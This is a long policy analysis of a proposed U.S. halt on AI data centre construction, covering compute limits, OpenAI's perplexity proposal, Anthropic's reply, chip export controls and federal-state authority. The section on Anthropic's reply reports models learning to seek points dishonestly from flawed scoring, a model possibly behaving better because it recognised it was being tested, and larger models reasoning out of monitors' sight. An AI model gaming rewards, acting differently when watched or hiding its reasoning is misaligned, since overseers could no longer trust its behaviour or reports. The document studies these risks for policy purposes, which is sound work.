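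Better algorithms need no new equipment. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an older study, found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) produced central estimates from fourfold to eightfold, with a margin of error from no gain to tenfold.

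The lowest and highest estimates measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed, so its figure leaves out the benefit of better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the total gain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at how quickly developers reduce the computing needed to match a capability that others have already reached. Catching up is much easier than moving ahead because developers can copy published methods and learn from the leading model's answers.

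Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If computing power grew fourfold a year without a freeze and algorithms improved threefold, the two gains together would be equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing power. A freeze on new capacity would leave only the threefold gain from algorithms. Measured in doublings, progress would continue at 44 percent of its earlier pace.

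| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Time to make up for one year of lost growth | Pace during a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 3 years | 25% |
| Epoch AI, older study | 2.8-fold | 16 months | 43% |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 15 months | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4-fold to 8-fold | 8 to 12 months | 50% to 60% |
| MIRI, catching up only | 60-fold | 4 months | 75% |

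A freeze would therefore meaningfully delay the development of models more dangerous than today's, perhaps cutting the pace by half. It would do much less to stop other developers from reproducing a dangerous model that already exists.

Algorithmic progress might slow during a freeze. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most valuable improvements help mainly in large training runs. For very small models, a decade of new algorithms may have cut the compute needed for training by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over the same period. Companies that could not make their runs larger might find fewer improvements of this kind.

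Recent history gives some reason to doubt that a chip shortage alone would slow AI much. After GPT-4, according to Transformer, developers ran out of GPUs for much larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Developers had turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. The shortage was a much milder constraint than a freeze, however, because the companies' total computing power kept growing.

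These rates are a serious problem for any threshold in megawatts. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, a site needs less than a quarter of the power it needed the year before to train an equally capable model. To keep up, a 20 MW threshold would have to fall to under 5 MW after one year and 1.1 MW after two. A threshold that low would cover a room with fewer than ten of Nvidia's standard AI racks.

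### What companies could do with the chips they have

The 96 sites in Epoch AI's dataset have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, if New Carlisle's efficiency is typical. Running constantly, they could complete about 1,500 training runs a year, each using 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies use many of these chips to serve customers, but they can switch them to training at any time.

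Suppose a company uses 20 percent of its chips for training, 60 percent to answer customers and the rest for experiments. Moving a third of the customer chips to training would double its training capacity without a new building. The company would lose revenue and probably have to raise prices or limit free use. A construction halt might therefore make chatbots slower or more expensive well before it had much effect on the largest training runs.

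A company can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google did in 2023 for its first Gemini model. In pretraining, the chips must exchange results constantly, which is harder over long distances. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because machines in different states can attempt separate tasks and send back only the results. Two 15 MW sites could together complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four and a half months. The moratorium bill counts "otherwise connected" sites as one, but a court might not apply that phrase to buildings 500 miles apart that are linked only by a fiber-optic cable.

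AI systems have begun to do AI research, which makes existing chips more valuable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI research by AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. The uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold, and companies could make up for a year of lost construction in less than eight months.

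But AI systems that do research also run on chips. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between running more of these AI researchers and giving them the computing power to test their ideas. A construction halt might therefore have its greatest effect once AI does nearly all the research and more chips mean more researchers, which is the stage that most worries the halt's supporters. The halt would have to begin well before then, since a data center that opens in 2027 would be available for that work in 2028.

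### Chips, training runs, research or capability

Governments could limit something closer to the danger than a building. The main choices differ in what inspectors would need to see.

| What the law limits | What inspectors would check | Main way around the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings or megawatts | Construction sites and power supply | Better chips, better algorithms and existing sites |
| Chips | Factory sales and a register of owners | Better algorithms and longer training |
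| Training runs | Training code and records of chip use | Better algorithms and several smaller runs |
| Computing used for AI research | Records of what each group of chips is doing | Describing research as product work |
| Capability | The model itself | Manipulating the test |

A limit on capability would address the danger most directly, but nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's help. A limit on construction would be easier to verify because satellite images show construction sites. A limit on chips would fall between the two in both directness and ease of verification, and it would also cover chips that a company installs in an existing building.

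Limits on training runs have become weaker as models need less computing. California's and New York's AI safety laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected that a draft federal bill with the lower threshold would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right that it would reach beyond the largest companies. About 1,400 H100s could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in seven months, and a well-funded start-up could afford the $35 million to $56 million they would cost. One remedy would be to apply the law only to companies that also spend more than a certain amount on computing each year.

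A newer idea is to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for what counts toward such a limit. They would exclude safety research and some product work, so that a company could still use its remaining chips. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss research that speeds up AI development. Inspectors would need detailed records from inside the company, and companies would have a strong incentive to label restricted research as exempt work.

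Governor Newsom's administration has recommended that California be able to cap the computing power a company devotes to AI systems that do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Unlike a building limit, such a cap would apply to chips that companies already own. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendation.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

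On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggested that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits should change over time. They did not give a figure for the first limit or say who would enforce it.

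Their suggested measure, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how well it predicts, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 predicts as well, on average, as if it had narrowed each choice to two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called "loss." Pachocki wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss on OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He expects further dramatic abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed loss until they reach a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for today's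 practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity has a large advantage over megawatts and operations as a measure, because it falls when a model improves through better algorithms as well as through more chips. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But companies use different test data. Anthropic's best public model scores 0.237 and OpenAI's scores 0.761, each on its own company's data, so the scores can't be used to tell which model is better. Microsoft's AI chief raised the same problem, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A shared limit would need a common test that no company had used in training.

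### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own scores on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which Pachocki had also acknowledged. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with an index that combines many tests of ability. The figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

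| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously.

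Kaplan also thinks companies could easily manipulate the score. A developer could change the last part of pretraining so that the model predicted text slightly worse but performed just as well after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for better text prediction, so the change would cost the company almost nothing. The company could make a model do worse on tests of useful work only by damaging its product or lying.

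His third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of automated training tasks, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to seek points dishonestly. In Anthropic's tests, its larger recent models misbehaved less. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better.

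That evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being watched. Larger models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan's first objection is much stronger and is enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit.

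Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to allow. A company would also wait some days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

All of these measures would apply in existing data centers and would let companies keep building new ones. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. The company can do that while keeping all its chips.

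## Would the computing power move abroad?

Opponents of a construction halt predict that companies barred from building in Ohio or Texas would build in other countries, and that China would take the lead in AI. Lacalle writes in the commentary reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026) that a moratorium "simply guarantees" that the data centers go up somewhere else. But AI data centers need advanced chips, and American export law covers nearly all of them, including those made in Taiwan. The federal government could therefore halt construction at home and also stop the chips from going abroad, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would do both.

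### Who has the computing power now

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures are based on customs records and include the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI gave a figure of 15 percent for China in May 2025, but that came from a list of known chip clusters, so the lower number does not mean that China has lost ground. Lacalle puts the American share of computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent.

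Companies can control computing power outside their home countries. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of it is overseas. Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. Counting these rentals, the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimates that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

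A country that stopped adding chips would quickly lose some of its share of the world's AI computing capacity. That capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the United States added no chips for a year while the rest of the world's capacity grew at that rate, the U.S. share would fall from 72 percent to about 50 percent.

### Where American companies could go

If Congress halted data center construction but left chip export rules unchanged, the companies that buy most of the world's AI chips would still want them. CNAS (2026), a Washington defense research group, says chip production is limiting the buildout. Any country with a building and power ready for the chips could therefore expect American customers.

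Few countries have enough such buildings. If the United States took 78 percent of new computing power, all other countries together would have to install about four and a half times as much as they do now to absorb the American share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW in a handful of very large sites planned outside the United States, China and Europe, which is more than the total power of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's dataset. Many of these planned sites will open late or never. Construction is also slow, and Lacalle gives 42 months for a 100 MW data center in Germany. Much of the lost American construction would therefore probably not happen anywhere in the first year of a halt, though a good deal of it could have moved abroad by the third or fourth year.

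Current export rules would make it easier for computing power to move abroad. The United States requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but not if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company could therefore respond to a halt in Texas by expanding its site in Malaysia, with little more than extra paperwork.

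### The moratorium bill's export ban

Section 4 of the bill before the U.S. Congress is meant to keep computing power from moving abroad. Once the bill is enacted, the commerce secretary would have to prohibit shipments of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The hardware includes chips and anything that contains them, such as servers, networking equipment and storage. The ban would apply only if the buyer would use the hardware in an AI data center or to train or run AI models at scale, so laptops and bank computers could still go abroad.

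No country could meet the condition at first, because the secretary would have to compare foreign laws with a description of statutes that Congress has not yet passed, on subjects from AI safety to union labor. The bill has no waiver or license procedure. It also has no exception for American companies, so the cloud company's Malaysian site would get no more chips.

The export ban would outlast the construction halt. Once Congress passed its safeguards and ended the halt, companies could build in the United States again, but exports to any country that had not passed similar safeguards would remain illegal.

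The bill's export ban has two gaps. The bill defines "artificial intelligence data center" only for the section on construction, so a court would have to decide whether the definition also applies to exports. More seriously, the ban covers hardware but not remote use of it, so a company in Shanghai or London could still rent chips in an existing data center in Virginia.

### Which foreign-made chips American law covers

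Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a server containing them may go straight from there to Japan. American law can still apply. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rulebook of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers:

- anything in the United States, and American-made goods anywhere in the world;
- foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 percent of their value;
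- certain foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose main equipment is.

The last rule is the one that matters for Taiwan, because chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and machinery. BIS kept the rule's worldwide version for AI chips when it rewrote other rules in November 2026. A covered chip remains under American jurisdiction even after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

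The moratorium bill takes its terms from the 2018 export control statute, which counts shipment from one foreign country to another as a "reexport," according to the text on FindLaw. The ban would therefore cover a server shipped from Taiwan to Japan, even if it never entered the United States.

American law does not cover chips that a Chinese company designs and makes with Chinese tools. It may cover those the company makes on older American machines, but BIS has no inspectors in Chinese factories. A permanent ban would also give Japanese, Korean and European firms a strong reason to develop chips and tools with no American technology, though that would take many years.

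### An ally, China and Taiwan under the ban

Japan has no law that requires government approval of AI products before release or union labor at data centers. A company that had ordered 10,000 Nvidia chips for a new site near Osaka would not receive them. Existing Japanese data centers could keep running but could not import replacements for broken chips.

Allies would suffer more from the ban than China would. About 18 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, and most of those countries can buy Nvidia's best chips today. Lacalle argues that they would turn to China instead. They probably would want to, but Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, so it could not soon supply Japan and Europe too.

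China would lose less because existing rules already keep the best American chips from it. The ban would replace case-by-case licensing with a flat prohibition for AI uses, and it would also cover weaker chips. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026. China could in theory escape the ban by passing comparable laws, and it already requires companies to register public chatbots with regulators before launch. But the older export controls would still apply, so China would gain almost nothing by complying.

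The ban would be an economic shock for Taiwan. TSMC could ship AI chips to almost no country except the United States, where their owners could not install them in new or upgraded AI data centers. Most of the world's production of advanced AI chips would have no lawful use until Congress acted. Together, the two halves of the bill would nearly freeze new AI computing power everywhere outside China. The United States would impose this freeze without consulting the other countries affected.

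### What the United States allows now

Current policy toward China has been much less consistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition caps shipments of a product to China at half of what American customers have received, according to the Federal Register. Under a construction halt, American purchases would end and the cap would stop rising.

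Lau and colleagues report, from licensing records that a House committee chair released, that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the approved chips would have raised China's total by roughly a fifth. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would exceed what China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

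Other chips reach China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, was about a third of China's computing power.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and a criminal investigation is still open. On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what they may buy.

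### The November rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips that they could not buy. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what its companies can use to train their most advanced models. Nearly all the computing power at the overseas sites that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is in the Malaysian state of Johor.

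BIS released a rule on November 16 that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to any data center outside the United States that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. Linked sites count as one data center. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule also applies if a data center takes on a Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a license, or they face future export restrictions.

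The rule's effect depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that stopping half of the rented computing would delay China's most advanced computing by five or six months by the end of 2028, or a little over a month for every 10 percentage points stopped. But the rule exempts chips used only for "commercial recommender systems," the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The largest Johor operator gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, TikTok's parent, so a generous reading of the exemption could leave much of the rented capacity in place.

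A court might also overturn part of the rule. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on the subject. A clear statute would be safer, especially if the United States wanted to promise other countries that it could control rented chips.

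### Three chip bills in the defense package

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips |
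| Chip Security Act | Require a means of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by allied companies such as ASML, after a period of negotiation with their governments |

Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. Eastland reports that the ban on chip sales would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described the ban in an earlier draft as permanent. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. But in 2025, Nvidia and the White House had a similar measure removed at this stage. This time, Trump has said repeatedly that he does not want China to have Blackwell chips.

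None of the three bills would stop an American company from moving its own data centers to a friendly country, because they are about China. If Congress halted construction at home, it would still need something like the moratorium bill's export ban to prevent such moves.

### Would China catch up?

China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. In 2025 it added 430 GW of wind and solar capacity and 78 GW of coal plants, according to Lacalle, and it can finish a 100 MW data center in less than a year. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to about 77,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

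Smuggled memory would be of limited help. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei obtained ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips get much more computing out of the same amount of memory.

A rough calculation shows how long a complete American freeze would have to last for China to catch up. It starts from the 7-to-1 American lead and assumes that China's computing power grows at a constant rate. The first row assumes that Chinese-made chips supply 35 percent of the growth that the Institute for Progress expects in 2027, and that no other chips enter the country.

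| China's source of new chips | Growth per year | American lead after a one-year freeze | Time for China to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own production only | 1.3-fold | 5.5 to 1 | 7 years |
| All sources, as the Institute for Progress expects | 1.9-fold | 3.8 to 1 | 3 years |
| All sources, at the world's recent rate | 2.6-fold | 2.8 to 1 | 2 years |

A one-year halt would therefore leave the United States well ahead in computing power even if export controls failed. Under an open-ended halt, it could lose its lead before the end of the decade, and much sooner without chip controls than with them. Lacalle is right that over several years, how fast a country adds computing power matters more than how much it already has, but he treats a pause of any length as equally dangerous.

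The American lead over China is much narrower in models than in chips. The best Chinese models perform about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If a freeze cut American progress to 44 percent of its earlier pace, as the middle estimates of algorithmic progress imply, and China kept going at full speed, Chinese models would catch up in about a year.

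China probably could not keep that speed, because its developers depend on American chips and would have less to copy if American progress slowed. If China's computing power also froze and its developers slowed to 75 percent of their earlier pace, as MIRI's catch-up estimate implies, they would need 21 months to catch up. Export controls could therefore give the United States most of an extra year. Even with those controls, a long American halt would not be safe for anyone whose main worry is a Chinese lead.

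### Pressure or provocation

Supporters of export conditions see them as a way to spread rules. A country that wants chips in quantity has nowhere else to buy them, and events around the November rule suggest that pressure works. The rule includes a warning that Commerce may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or put companies there on the Entity List. Days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia may have had its own reasons, but a government would need those records to enforce a limit on computing power.

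The moratorium bill would use the same pressure badly. Japan might agree to register its chips or test dangerous models if its chip supply depended on it. It is much less likely to rewrite its labor law or share out AI companies' profits to satisfy the U.S. Congress. A condition limited to AI safety and chip records would be easier for allies to meet and would serve the purpose better. Allies should also have a year or so to comply before shipments stop.

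China has described existing American policy as an attempt to hold it back. When its Commerce Ministry complained in September about an American monopoly on computing power, it also accused the United States of "pursuing technological hegemony," Common Dreams reported. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called for AI development that is "open, inclusive, beneficial to all." Both statements came before the November rule, and neither was about the moratorium bill. Still, Beijing seems very unlikely to welcome a ban whose exceptions depend on an American official's opinion of Chinese law.

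The moratorium bill is less open than current policy to the charge of hegemony, because the United States would also stop adding computing power, though it already has much more. Whether this would help or hurt in negotiations depends partly on what China could expect in return, and the bill doesn't offer it any chips. If the OVERWATCH Act passes with the defense bill, China will face a ban on the best chips regardless of what AI laws it adopts, so the moratorium bill's condition will have even less influence there.

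## Which government has the last word?

The moratorium bill would stop construction even in states that want data centers, while some of the industry's supporters want the federal government to override states that have paused construction. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, so Congress could override the states in most such disputes. But it has not yet passed a law that halts data centers or makes a state accept them. Until it does, a state can usually block a data center, except on federal land.

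### Who regulates a data center's electricity

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which a power plant sells to a utility or another reseller. States regulate retail sales to final customers, local distribution and nearly all decisions about where to build, as Womble Bond Dickinson's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* explains.

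Suppose a company plans a 300 MW data center in Pennsylvania. The township decides whether the company may build there, and the state utility commission regulates the site's retail electric service. The local utility asks PJM, the regional grid operator, for enough transmission service to supply the site, and PJM studies whether its lines can carry the extra power. FERC regulates that study and the charges for any new high-voltage equipment. Even if PJM approves the service, the company cannot build there if the township refuses the zoning.

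FERC may not regulate retail electricity sales. In 2025 Tri-State, a power supplier in the Mountain West, asked FERC to approve special terms for data centers and other very large customers. Tri-State described them as part of its wholesale service, but they included minimum demand and monthly caps for retail customers. FERC rejected the proposal. Citing the Supreme Court, it said it may not regulate retail sales "no matter how direct, or dramatic" their effect on wholesale rates.

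### FERC's orders of June 2026

The Energy Department wanted FERC to take a larger role. In October 2025 it proposed national procedures for connecting customers above 20 MW to the transmission grid, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*. It argued that these connections directly affect wholesale rates, which only FERC may regulate, according to JD Supra's *DOE Directs FERC to Address Large Load Interconnection Procedures*. States would keep control of retail sales. State regulators objected, according to White & Case. The department's argument is hard to limit, because a new steel mill or a growing suburb also affects wholesale rates.

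On June 18, 2026, FERC sent separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of issuing a national rule. It told the operators that their rules for large customers appeared unjust or unreasonable, and gave them 60 days to defend the rules or explain how they would change them. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggested applying new rules to any new customer that needs 50 MW or more at one site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts.

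Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) describes how the orders divide authority:

| FERC claims | States keep |
|---|---|
| Rates and terms of interstate transmission service for large customers | Terms of retail sales, including how customers share costs |
| The study of each request for that service | The choice of which companies may sell at retail |
| Upgrades to the transmission network and their cost | The location and construction of the data center |

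FERC declined to decide "at this time" how much further its authority over large customers extends, according to Mondaq. The Energy Department's broader theory therefore remains untested. McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders* reported that FERC Chairman Laura Swett argued six orders would bring lasting reform much sooner than one rule, and that FERC left the national proceeding open. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

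The orders do not cover ERCOT's grid in Texas, which trades little power with other states and is mostly outside FERC's authority. They also do not cover most of the Southeast, which has no regional operator to receive an order. FERC encouraged the Southeastern utilities to propose similar changes themselves. It regulates their transmission rates too, and could order changes later.

The operators filed their proposals in November. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a large customer's request. Even a fast study would only connect a data center to the grid sooner, and the data center would still need a building permit.

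### The PJM plan that FERC rejected

PJM expects to run short of power from 2027, mostly because of data centers. It proposed that new large customers either bring new generating capacity or agree to reduce their use of the grid before an emergency. On October 9, FERC rejected both parts of this plan because the limits on power use would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and appeared to discriminate against large customers, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*.

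PJM therefore can't single out data centers to lose power before homes and hospitals. Commissioner David Rosner thought data centers without critical functions should lose power first, but said state regulators must write that rule, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Texas already requires large users to be able to cut their demand in an emergency. PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., so it may have to work with many different rules during the same heat wave.

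FERC approved a registry of customers that need 50 MW or more. Utilities must report each one's location, power supply and planned growth in demand. The registry has no information about chips, but it would give a federal inspector a list of places to start looking.

Congress created this division of power by statute, so it can change it. The GRID Savings Act would widen FERC's authority over large customers. The ratepayer floor in the Affordability and Jobs Act already applies to retail charges, which FERC had left to the states.

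### A federal halt in a state that wants to build

If Congress passed the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, its power over interstate commerce would very probably be enough to halt construction in West Virginia, even if the state, which has overridden its own towns to attract data centers, wanted to keep building. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on marijuana that California allowed patients to grow at home for their own use. The Court reasoned that homegrown marijuana, taken together, could affect the national market. Federal regulation of a commercial data center with customers in many states is much easier to justify.

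West Virginia could reply that land use is a state matter. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1981, when it upheld federal rules for strip mining on private land. It has since required very clear language from Congress before reading a statute as taking over land-use decisions, most recently in its 2023 wetlands ruling. The moratorium bill would meet that standard because it explicitly forbids construction.

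Congress could not make West Virginia enforce the halt. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred most states from legalizing sports betting. Congress could have banned the betting itself, but it could not tell state legislatures which laws to pass or keep. State and local officials have the same protection. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court ruled that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on gun buyers.

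Congress could therefore forbid a company to build a data center, but it could not order the state to stop issuing air permits or order county inspectors to visit the site, so the energy secretary would need federal inspectors. A federal ban can work badly without state help. Marijuana is illegal under federal law, but shops in many states sell it openly. Large data centers would be much easier to police than marijuana shops, but the bill also covers small AI sites, which would need more inspectors.

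Congress has lawful ways to get a state's help:

- **Money.** In 1987 the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten a state's entire Medicaid funding to make it expand the program.
- **A choice.** Congress can let a state run a program to federal standards and have a federal agency run it if the state declines. Many air permits work this way.
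- **A duty to consider.** In 1982 the Court upheld a law that made state utility regulators consider federal standards but let them say no. The Ratepayer Protection Act copied that design.

### A federal push in a state that has paused

Under *Murphy*, Congress could not get data centers built in New York during the state's pause by ordering the state's environmental department to issue permits. It could instead give companies that meet federal conditions a federal right to build, and make conflicting state rules unenforceable against them. The Court in *Murphy* accepted laws of this kind, including one that protects airlines from state regulation of fares.

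Interstate gas pipelines are the closest model. A company with FERC's approval may build across a state that objects and can force landowners to sell. But the Clean Water Act lets states block a project by refusing it a certificate, and in 2016 New York used that power to stop a pipeline that FERC had approved. A law that overrode only state statutes would still let New York do the same to a data center that needed a federal wetlands permit.

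Congress has also limited local zoning before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lets towns decide where cell towers go, but they may not shut out wireless service and must rule on applications within a reasonable time. The act also forbids states to block companies from providing telecommunications services. WilmerHale's *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026) reports that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has suggested a bolder use of the act, applying that provision against some state rules on AI.

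The theory is weak for most data centers. The provision protects services that transmit information unchanged, but an AI data center takes in a question and sends back something new. The provision might protect "carrier hotels," buildings where telecommunications networks connect to one another.

The Clean Air Act could limit a long state pause on data centers. If New York's pause lasted beyond the act's one-year deadline for deciding on major air permits, a developer planning large gas turbines could probably ask a court to order a decision. The state could still refuse the permit on proper grounds.

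Neither party seems ready to override the states. Trump wrote in August that communities rejecting data centers will "end up being backwards and poor," as Reason reported, but his legislative framework asks Congress to leave zoning alone. He could not override New York's pause by executive order unless a statute authorized it, and a Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass one.

### State laws that burden interstate commerce

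A developer might argue that a state moratorium is unconstitutional even if Congress does nothing. Courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as forbidding states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or, more rarely, from placing a clearly excessive burden on interstate trade. Lawyers call this rule the dormant commerce clause because it applies where Congress has not acted.

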